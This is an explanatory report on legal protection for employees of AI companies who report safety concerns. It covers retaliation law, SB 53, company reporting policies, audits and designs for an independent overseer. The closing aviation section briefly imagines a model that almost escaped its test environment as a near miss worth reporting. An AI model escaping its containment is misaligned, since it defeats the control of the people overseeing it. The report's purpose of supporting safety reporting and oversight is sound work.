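The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, does not protect a disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law" or that reveals information an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. Neither exception applies to a report to an inspector general (IG). The Supreme Court interpreted the first exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

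Robert MacLean was an air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its marshals of a hijacking plot. A few days later it canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. MacLean asked a supervisor about this and called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter. The TSA restored the missions within 24 hours of the story. It later learned he was the source and fired him in 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", which is unclassified but which TSA regulations keep confidential.

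The Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015). In the opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court read "law" to mean a statute because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, and because an agency could otherwise defeat the act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The statute behind the TSA's rules did not help the government either, because it left the agency to decide what to keep secret. The government warned that a ruling for MacLean would let any of 60,000 TSA employees decide alone what to reveal. The Court called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress or the president.

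The reasoning in *MacLean* suggests that an agency cannot remove a federal employee's protection by marking a document "privileged", although the case did not involve a privilege. Executive privilege is not a statute. The second exception would not cover a message about an AI model's release date unless the message contained classified information. A developer's trade secrets are a harder case, because a criminal statute forbids federal officials from revealing them without legal authority.

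### Employees of private AI companies

The contractor statutes, sections 4701 and 4712, do not contain the words "specifically prohibited by law", so a contractor's employee does not need the ruling to answer a claim of privilege. The ruling still helps by analogy, because a court that refused to widen a written exception should be slow to read an unwritten one into these sections.

SB 53's section on retaliation, as published by FindLaw, also has no exception for privileged information. But California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate lawyer-client confidentiality or reveal trade secrets. An employee without safety duties has to rely on section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, and so should describe what a test showed but leave out unpublished test methods. The federal trade-secret immunity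 in section 1833(b) limits lawsuits but does not expressly bar a company from firing anyone.

Under federal procurement rules, section 4712 gives no right to disclose classified information. An engineer who tells an IG that a lawyer's memo exists risks, at most, a dispute with the company, but one who sends the classified assessment through an unauthorized channel will probably lose the retaliation claim and also risks prosecution.

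### The steps of proof

Under the contractor statutes and SB 53, a retaliation case has five steps:

1. **Protected disclosure.** The employee reported something the statute covers to a recipient it lists, and reasonably believed it. The belief can turn out to be wrong.
2. **Knowledge.** Someone who made or influenced the employer's decision knew about the report, or suspected it.
3. **Adverse action.** The employer fired or demoted the employee, or did something else that the statute forbids.
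4. **Contributing factor.** The report played some part in the decision, even if other reasons mattered more.
5. **The employer's defense.** The employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The employee has to prove the first four steps only on the balance of probabilities. "Clear and convincing" is a higher standard, roughly "highly probable", so the employee still wins if the evidence shows only that the company would probably have fired them anyway.

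Sections 4701 and 4712 take these burdens from the law on federal employees. That law also makes the fourth step easier to prove, because an employee can do so by showing that the decision-maker knew of the report and acted soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to infer a connection. SB 53 sets the same two standards of proof but has no rule about timing, so a judge would weigh the dates with the other evidence.

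California applies the same standards to section 1102.5, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The court rejected an older framework that requires the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide from a law firm that represents employers, says the decision made such claims harder for employers to defend against. Workers who sue under New York's section 740 still generally have to show pretext.

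SB 53 also gives employees a faster remedy than section 4701, under which they may have to wait seven months before suing. Under SB 53, an employee can go directly to court and ask for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, by showing reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the firing would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

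LawAI identifies two weaknesses in California's SB 53. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a developer with revenue above $500 million, so any deterrence has to come from employees' own lawsuits. The law also lets anyone it covers report in good faith through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, but it protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reported sincerely but without reasonable cause would have no claim under the law if the company identified them.

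### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused Beiermeister of sexually discriminating against a male employee. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", as The Currency also reports. According to TechSpot's summary, OpenAI says nothing she had raised led to the decision.

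The public facts fit both accounts. She objected and then lost her job, which is some evidence of a connection. But a company might fire any executive it found had discriminated against a colleague, regardless of their views on adult content. To choose between the accounts, a court would want evidence, nearly all of it held by OpenAI, about when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who fired the executive had discussed her objections, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against others.

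The contributing-factor standard is meant to reduce this difficulty. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same standard, does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report helped cause the decision. Beiermeister might not benefit from this standard, because she would first need a protected disclosure. Opposing a product decision is not in itself a report that someone broke the law, and sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

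### When the company withholds the evidence

A judge can handle a claim of privilege without ending the case. The judge can read the document privately, order the company to release it with the legal advice blacked out, or issue a protective order that restricts who may see it and how they may use it. But California's evidence rules generally prevent a judge from demanding to read a lawyer-client communication to decide whether it is privileged. Federal judges can do so more freely, which is one advantage of suing under section 4701.

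Company lawyers who lose their jobs have tested these rules most directly. Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, a married couple, were in-house lawyers at International Game Technology, a maker of gambling machines. They told their superiors that someone might have misled shareholders about a valuable patent before a merger, and the company fired them both. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), a federal appeals court let their Sarbanes-Oxley lawsuit go ahead, holding that a judge should use protective measures to limit the risk to confidential information rather than dismiss the case. A jury later found for the couple.

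Sanford Wadler was the top lawyer at Bio-Rad, a maker of laboratory equipment, when he told its board's audit committee in 2013 that he suspected bribery in China. The company fired him four months later. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories*, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that he could use privileged information that was reasonably necessary to prove his case, because federal securities rules overrode California's stricter duty of confidentiality. One of the most damaging pieces of evidence was file metadata, not legal advice. It showed that a critical performance review Bio-Rad relied on, dated before the firing, had been created a month after it. Wadler won millions of dollars at trial. In 2019 an appeals court overturned part of the verdict for reasons unrelated to privilege, but upheld his claim under California law.

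These rulings depend on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules for lawyers. A lawyer with only a California claim is in a weaker position because the state's supreme court held in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994) that a judge must dismiss an in-house lawyer's case if the lawyer cannot prove it without breaching the privilege. Engineers need the Sarbanes-Oxley rulings less because they can usually testify about tests they ran themselves.

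Withholding privileged evidence hurts the side that needs it to prove its case. If a developer's lawyers discussed an engineer's report with the manager who fired the engineer, and the company withholds those messages, the engineer may have trouble proving that the manager knew about the report. But the company also has less evidence for its own defense, which it must prove to a higher standard. It generally cannot tell a jury that its lawyers' investigation justified the firing while refusing to show what they found.

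### State secrets

The government can block a lawsuit more completely, even one between private parties, by claiming the state-secrets privilege, which protects information whose release would endanger national security. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. If a court accepts the claim, no amount of need overcomes the privilege. The judge may exclude the secret evidence and let the case continue, or dismiss the case if it cannot go on without that evidence or if the defendant would need it for a defense.

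Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator for the FBI, reported suspected security breaches and poor translations in her unit. The FBI ended her contract in 2002. She sued, and in 2004 a judge dismissed the case after the government claimed the state-secrets privilege. Six months later the Justice Department's inspector general published an unclassified summary of his review. He found that her allegations had been at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision to end her contract. He could establish this fourth step of a retaliation case because he could read records that she could not use in court, but his finding did not revive her lawsuit.

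### Losing a security clearance

An agency can end an employee's career by revoking a security clearance, without formally firing the person for making a report. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine facility lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. Courts have since applied *Egan* to most lawsuits that would require them to second-guess an agency's clearance decision.

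The employer's own decisions are easier to challenge. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), a defense contractor fired an engineer of Iranian descent after the government denied him a clearance. He said the company had kept other engineers who lost their clearances. A federal appeals court let his discrimination claim proceed because a judge could decide whether the job really required a clearance without reviewing the government's denial. An AI engineer alleging retaliation could also argue that the job didn't require a clearance if most of the developer's testing work was unclassified.

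Section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code also forbids officials to use a security clearance to punish a protected disclosure, and it covers contractors' employees. The employee appeals within the agency and can then ask a panel of IGs to review the outcome. The agency needs only to show that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, and the reviewer must give "utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. No court reviews the result. In one clearance case, staff in the clearance office asked what in the case counted as whistleblowing, according to documents published by The Black Vault, a private archive. The Defense Department's IG did not substantiate the complaint.

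An official can also remove someone from a project without changing their security clearance. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) investigated a complaint that a government civilian had told Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to take a contractor employee off a contract. The employee had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that civilian. In a case like this, the company may have no motive of its own to retaliate, and the employee has to show the official's knowledge and motive.

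### How often complaints succeed

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. The table shows how its cases ended in fiscal year 2023, the latest year with a published breakdown. It also totals six years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases, the closest comparison for an AI employee who reports deception of investors. The figures come from OSHA, and the percentages and six-year totals are calculated from them.

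| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| Employee withdrew | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

Employees rarely win a formal finding, but that does not mean retaliation is rare. Employers have good reason to settle strong cases before OSHA decides them, and the table does not give the settlement terms. Some dismissed complaints were filed too late or were not covered by any statute. The table also omits court outcomes and people who never complained, and it has no category for AI safety.

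Most retaliation complaints to OSHA don't become cases; in fiscal year 2025 it received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. It also completed 3,245 investigations but has not said how they ended. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a commentary by the employers' law firm Conn Maciel Carey, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The administration wants to move enforcement of 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower statutes to a new civil rights office in the Department of Labor. If Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, complaints under it might go there too.

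The Defense Department's figures are smaller still. From April to September 2025, its IG office closed nine investigations of whistleblower reprisal and substantiated one, against Honeywell, according to DoD OIG (2026). In August the Air Force was still reviewing what to do about Honeywell. The nine cases could involve soldiers and civil servants as well as contractors' employees. Without the number of complaints received, a new complainant's chances can't be reliably estimated from the one-in-nine figure. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which uses the administration's name "Department of War", lists 15 completed investigations for the next six months, but that total combines reprisal with misconduct by senior officials and restrictions on service members.

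### The engineer's retaliation case

Suppose the engineer, an employee in California, reports the missing results to the Defense Department's IG. Two months later the developer fires the engineer and says the reason was a breach of its rules on confidential files.

| Step in the hypothetical case | The engineer's evidence | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | The dated report to the IG; the engineer's own knowledge of the tests | The contract did not require the results |
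| Knowledge | The IG asked about a test that only three people ran | The manager did not know who had reported it |
| Adverse action | The dismissal letter | None |
| Contributing factor | Two months between the report and the firing; good reviews until then | The file breach was the only reason |
| Employer's defense | Colleagues copied similar files and kept their jobs | It fires everyone who does this |

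The developer's first answer is weak, because the engineer needed only a reasonable belief. It is harder to prove that the manager knew who made the report. The IG's duty to protect the engineer's identity makes retaliation less likely, but it also lets the manager deny knowing. Messages in which managers guessed at the source would help, and the IG can subpoena them while investigating the firing.

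The fifth step would probably decide the case. If the engineer gave the IG only the names and locations of the test files, the developer has little reason to give for the firing other than the report. If the engineer downloaded the whole testing archive, the developer may be able to show that it has fired other people for doing the same, and could win even though the report was protected.

The engineer does not need the other three records to prove retaliation. The lawyer's memo concerns the omission, and the chief executive's message would matter only if it mentioned the engineer or the report. The classified assessment is best left out, because making it central to the lawsuit would invite the government to claim the state-secrets privilege. If SB 53 also applies, the engineer can ask a California court for temporary reinstatement while the IG investigates the firing.

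## Building the company's side of the channel

A company can prevent many retaliation disputes by ensuring that managers accused in a report neither receive it nor learn who made it. In the hypothetical case, the engineer's own manager may have left out the test results. The developer will hear of the omission before the Defense Department's inspector general (IG) does only if the engineer can tell someone who does not answer to that manager.

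### California's legal minimum

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the section reproduced on FindLaw, the company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. Illinois's SB 315 contains a matching duty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades nine AI companies.

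A company can meet this minimum with a weak channel. An accused executive does not see the quarterly report, but may still supervise the people who run the process. A concern that arrives just after a quarterly report may take three months to reach a director.

Enforcement is also limited. The penalty section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. It does not list failing to run the internal channel. A developer could make its channel more credible by writing it into the framework, because the attorney general could then seek the penalty if the developer ignored it.

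The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A defense contractor could rely on this exception only if its contract forbade something the channel requires, such as updating an employee on the investigation of a classified test.

### What a working channel needs

| Element | Failure it prevents | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake point that executives do not control | An accused manager closes the case | Intake staff need a manager's approval to open one |
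| Anonymous two-way contact | Investigators cannot ask the source a question | The company closes reports as too vague without asking for more |
| Preservation of evidence | Logs and drafts disappear | A file's history has a gap after the date of the report |
| Deadlines | A review goes on until the model is on sale | The person who reported hears nothing for more than a month |
| Route to independent directors | Management judges a complaint about itself | Directors first hear of the concern from a regulator or the press |
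| Right to go outside at any stage | The company uses its own process to delay a report to the government | Managers ask staff to tell them before contacting an authority |

Directors who do not work for the company should hire the head of the intake team and set that person's pay. Some companies pay an outside firm to run the reporting line, which makes it harder for executives to read the reports first. But neither SB 53 nor section 4701 lists a hotline firm as a protected recipient. The company should therefore name an employee with authority to investigate as the formal recipient of every report, to give each one the best chance of counting as a protected disclosure.

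When an anonymous source works on a small team, investigators can protect the source by requesting the records of several tests at once, so that the request doesn't single out the people who ran one of them.

When a report arrives, someone outside the accused team should copy the logs, drafts and messages and suspend automatic deletion before the accused managers hear about the report. The engineer who filed it then has less reason to risk dismissal by copying files. The Future of Life Institute gave none of the nine companies it scored any points for a policy on how long to keep reports and investigation files.

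The company may have its own legal deadline. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An employee's report could count as discovery, so somebody has to read new reports every day.

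A report should go to independent directors automatically if it accuses an executive or alleges that the company misled a government. If the intake team decides case by case, executives can pressure the team to keep a report from the board.

### Reporting policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their reporting policies. Google DeepMind doesn't publish its own, though Google's general code of conduct is public and the company described its policy in a survey for the index.

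| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct; any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of Google's code; AI safety commitments, according to the index |
| Recipients | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators | Emergency alert system, general forum, anonymous channel | Several, which the code lists |
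| Anonymity | Anonymous line that allows replies | Anonymous channel; full marks in the index for allowing replies | No points in the index for an anonymous line that allows replies |
| Retaliation | Prohibited, with discipline up to dismissal | Prohibited | Prohibited, including against the extended workforce |
| Outside reporting | Any public authority, including Congress, without telling the company | Full marks in the index for explaining it to staff | Full marks in the index, partly for protecting some disclosures to the media |

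In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, its Compliance team consults experts and decides whether to pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for an answer. SB 53 requires monthly updates, so this process falls short unless OpenAI has another procedure for covered employees.

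The same facts can count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, and an intentional violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct. An employee who believes a manager broke the framework on purpose should say so in the report, because an allegation of misconduct comes with an investigation and a target date.

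Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's earlier practice of sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now manages the anonymous line. However, the policy does not list a director as a recipient, so an employee with a complaint about an executive depends on Compliance to take it to the board.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey that its policy was not public. It has since published one that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. AIWI found it unclear how this fits with Anthropic's internal rules on other violations. Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for breaches of the voluntary policy, and it uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework,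 to comply with SB 53. An employee who wants to report an SB 53 violation anonymously should first check that the channel accepts such reports. In the index, Anthropic got no points for deadlines or for a separate route for complaints about executives.

Anthropic's policy averaged 5.7 out of 10 on the index, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4. These differences mean little. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way contact, although its policy describes a line that lets Compliance reply to an anonymous source, and full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6. More seriously, none of the three earned any points for measuring whether its channel works, or for watching for retaliation for a year after a case closes. AI companies could also publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do.

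Five other companies in the index have no public policy: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. xAI, Alibaba and Mistral have said they have internal rules or protections, but outsiders cannot check these. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that is not public either. In mid-2026 Meta was drafting a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks that would eventually send all reports to its Chief AI Officer. SB 53 would require an exception for reports accusing that officer.

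### Outsiders inside the company

An outsider with access to the test files might notice an omission that no employee dares to report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

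How useful outsiders are as a channel depends on who appoints and pays them, whether they can go to a public authority without permission, and whether staff can speak to them privately. The existing contracts with outside testers that companies described in the index survey suggest what terms to expect if nobody negotiates better ones.

**Appointment and pay.** Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models. It reported no financial ties to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or to the US and British government testing institutes, but that statement did not cover the testing firms Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. A company that accepts an embedded evaluator voluntarily can normally choose the evaluator and decline to renew the contract, and the same will probably be true of the accord's auditor.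 An Illinois developer will not be able to cancel the audit, but it may still choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. A fixed term, a fee paid in advance and a rule that only independent directors can dismiss the evaluator or auditor would all reduce the company's influence.

The members of the accord's board committee would be directors of the company. The committee could receive complaints about executives if no executive sits on it. If the board gives it the power, it could also waive the company's attorney-client privilege, which no auditor can do. The accord is less useful to an employee whose concern involves the White House, because President Trump said he would name the person who oversees it.

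Neither SB 53 nor section 4701 lists embedded evaluators as recipients, so an engineer who confides only in an evaluator may have no statutory protection. The company can add the evaluator to its reporting policy and keep managers and lawyers out of the evaluator's interviews with staff, but a policy gives weaker protection than a statute. An engineer who talks to an evaluator should also send the concern to a recipient covered by statute.

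**Reporting to an authority.** OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they learn before a model's release. METR has published after such a review and said OpenAI's changes did not alter its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of testers' findings and has the final say on the content. These terms concern publication, but a broad confidentiality agreement could also deter a tester from contacting the government, despite the trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b). An evaluator's contract should therefore name the authorities they may contact without asking or notifying the developer.

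Even with weaker terms, embedded evaluators could improve on current practice because they would see more of a model's development. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the company had deployed the model widely among its staff, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. METR has started a pilot with OpenAI to assess some risks regularly over a longer period.

### Commissioning an audit that can serve as evidence

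A developer that wants regulators and courts to be able to use an audit's findings should keep the audit separate from legal advice. It can take these steps:

1. The board's safety committee hires the auditor and pays from the safety or operations budget, not the legal department's.
2. The contract states a practical purpose, such as checking whether safety reports to customers match the test results, and does not mention legal advice or expected lawsuits.
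3. The auditor lists each log, draft and test file by name and date, so that an investigator can request the originals.
4. The auditor puts the factual findings in a written report and sends it to management, the independent directors and any relevant regulator at the same time.
5. The company can point out factual errors, but the auditor decides what to change and keeps the earlier drafts.
6. The company's lawyers write any legal advice about the findings in a separate memo, which can stay privileged.

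These steps make a privilege claim hard to sustain, though a judge would still decide any dispute. The fourth step is especially useful because a company cannot easily claim that a report was confidential legal advice after sending it to a regulator.

The company's lawyers may object that an opponent could use an unprivileged report in a lawsuit, so managers will ask for narrower audits. That risk is real for voluntary audits, but a law that requires an audit and sets its scope reduces it. The auditor can also put dangerous technical details in a restricted annex so that the main report can circulate without them.

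### When internal reporting is enough

Engineers familiar with a model can repeat a test or postpone a release within hours, much faster than an inspector general can investigate. Internal reporting also limits how many people learn dangerous details, such as the biological tasks a model completed. This is a weaker reason to avoid the authorities, because an employee can name a test without describing it, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

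Many employees prefer to report internally first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data showing that three-quarters of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter within their organizations. They all eventually went to the SEC, so the figure does not measure how often internal reporting works.

In the hypothetical case, internal reporting works only if the missing results reach the Defense Department. If the developer confirms the omission and sends a corrected report within two weeks, the engineer may have little left to tell the IG. The engineer should go to the IG at once if:

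- the department is about to approve a payment or use the model on the basis of the incomplete report
- test logs or drafts start to disappear
- the people responsible for the omission take over the investigation
- the developer admits the omission but refuses to tell the department

If none of these happens, a month is a sensible limit on waiting for an update, because SB 53 requires one by then. The hypothetical engineer does not have to wait that long, or report internally at all, before going to the IG.

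## Building an independent public overseer

If the developer in the hypothetical case refuses to correct its report, the engineer has to rely on someone outside the company, but each outsider has a weakness. The president can dismiss an inspector general (IG). A complaint about the Director of National Intelligence took more than eight months to reach Congress. A company usually chooses its own auditor.

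An independent overseer is a body outside the company that can receive a concern, obtain the evidence and act, and that those accused cannot block or dismiss. No federal body fully meets that definition. Five tests show where a body falls short:

1. Who appoints the overseer, and who can remove it?
2. Who can stop a report?
3. What evidence can the overseer compel?
4. Who decides disputes over privilege?
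5. Must the overseer answer the person who reported, and publish what it finds?

The table applies them to five kinds of body. Its examples include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for independent commissions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for offices serving Congress, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for chartered industry regulators. FINRA is a private nonprofit that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

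| Body | Appointment and removal | Who can stop a report | Evidence it can compel | Who decides privilege disputes | Duty to answer and publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector general | The president, for most large agencies | Some agency heads, on national security grounds | Agency records; company documents | Judges for a company's claims; in practice the White House for its own | No duty to answer a safety concern; must post recommendations |
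| Independent commission | The president, with Senate consent to appointments | The commissioners | Company documents and testimony | Judges | No duty to answer; publishes its orders |
| Office serving Congress | The president nominates its head; removal takes an act of Congress or impeachment | Its own managers, who put requests from Congress first | Agency records; some contractor records | Judges, but the White House can block some lawsuits | No duty to answer an individual; publishes most reports |
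| State attorney general | Usually the state's voters | Nobody in the federal government, unless Congress overrides the state's law | Company documents and testimony, but generally not federal records | Judges | Varies; California requires a yearly anonymized summary |
| Chartered industry regulator | Its board, which includes industry members | Its staff or the supervising agency | Members' documents and testimony | Its own panels, then the supervising agency and judges | No duty to answer; publishes disciplinary decisions |

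State attorneys general are the best protected against being removed or having a report blocked, but they cannot make a federal department open its files. The GAO can see many of those files but cannot punish a developer. The hypothetical engineer would therefore gain more from reporting to both than from reporting to a stronger version of either one.

### What the Constitution allows

For 90 years Congress tried to insulate commissions from the White House by letting the president dismiss their members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could, ending the limits on dismissing FTC members. The Court reasoned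 that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it for him.

The Supreme Court treated the FTC as executive because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. A new AI commission with any of these powers would probably have to answer to the president too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of existing commissions at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI regulator would not have.

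The justices did not decide how far Congress can restrict the removal of lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general remove an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, only for good cause. But *A President Unbound*, a critical commentary on *Slaughter*, argues that the justices effectively overruled more than the one precedent they named. Congress would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on *Morrison* to protect a prosecutor for AI cases.

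Congress can't solve the problem by keeping the power of removal for itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a budget law that let the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, determine spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress can remove the Comptroller General for listed causes by joint resolution, which the president must sign unless Congress overrides his veto. The Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

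These decisions leave little room for a federal enforcer that neither the president nor Congress controls, but more room for an office that gathers information. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate, and said Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It also called investigative power over private parties executive when an agency uses it to enforce the law. An office that collects test results so that Congress can supervise defense contracts is therefore legally safer than one that investigates developers in order to fine them.

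The majority also argued that freeing an agency from the president tends to make it more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. This is a fair concern for an office serving Congress. If the president's party controls both chambers, the committees may ignore an embarrassing report, so members of the minority party should receive it too.

Procedural rules could limit a president's influence without restricting his power to remove anyone. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to act. But under either rule, a president could leave an AI commission unable to decide cases by firing enough members, as happened to the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025. A better rule would let a minority of members open an inquiry and require a supermajority to close one.

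### The energy task force cases

Two lawsuits from the early 2000s sought records of industry advice to the White House. In January 2001 President George W. Bush put Vice President Dick Cheney in charge of a task force on energy policy. Its official members all worked for the government, but it also heard from energy companies. Two House Democrats asked the GAO to find out whom the task force had met and what it had discussed. Cheney refused to hand over the records.

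Comptroller General David Walker sued Vice President Dick Cheney in February 2002, the first time the GAO had gone to court to get records from an executive official. In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether the GAO was entitled to the records. Walker had suffered no personal injury, and neither a chamber of Congress nor a committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the lawsuit. The GAO did not appeal, and its final report in 2003 could not determine how much companies had influenced the energy policy.

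In 2017 Congress amended the GAO's statute to say expressly that the Comptroller General may sue for agency records. That answers part of Bates's reasoning, but a statute cannot remove the constitutional requirement of a real injury. The law still lets the president or his budget director block a GAO lawsuit over certain deliberative or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations.

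Judicial Watch, a conservative group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental one, instead relied on a federal statute that requires advisory committees with private members to open many of their records. The groups argued that executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. A trial judge let them request documents to prove it, and an appeals court said Cheney should claim executive privilege over particular documents if he objected.

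The Supreme Court disagreed in *Cheney v. District Court* (2004). It held that judges must consider the burden on the White House before making it claim privilege item by item against broad requests in a civil lawsuit. The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled against the groups in 2005, holding that outsiders count as members of a committee only if they have a vote or veto over its decisions.

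The public learned more from records held elsewhere. Lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act led the Energy Department and other agencies to release thousands of pages in 2002. An overseer seeking the chief executive's message in the hypothetical case should likewise start with the company's copy. It should ask for that one message by date and sender, because a request that narrow avoids the objection that succeeded in 2004. It should also get a committee's formal backing before going to court.

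### Aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground after a similar misunderstanding about their clearance. The crew told United, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a reporting program, but many pilots did not trust their regulator with their mistakes. In 1976, NASA began receiving the reports instead.

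The Aviation Safety Reporting System works in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts contact the person if they need more detail.
3. They return the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof of the report, and remove identifying details from their own copy.
4. They send warnings about hazards to the FAA and the industry, and add the anonymous account to a public database.

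The FAA's own rules prevent it from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

An AI version could work well for near misses, such as a model that almost escaped its test environment. Engineers might report their own errors to a body that could not punish them, and other developers could learn from the warning. The returned slip is also worth copying, because it gives employees dated evidence that they made a report without leaving their names in the file.

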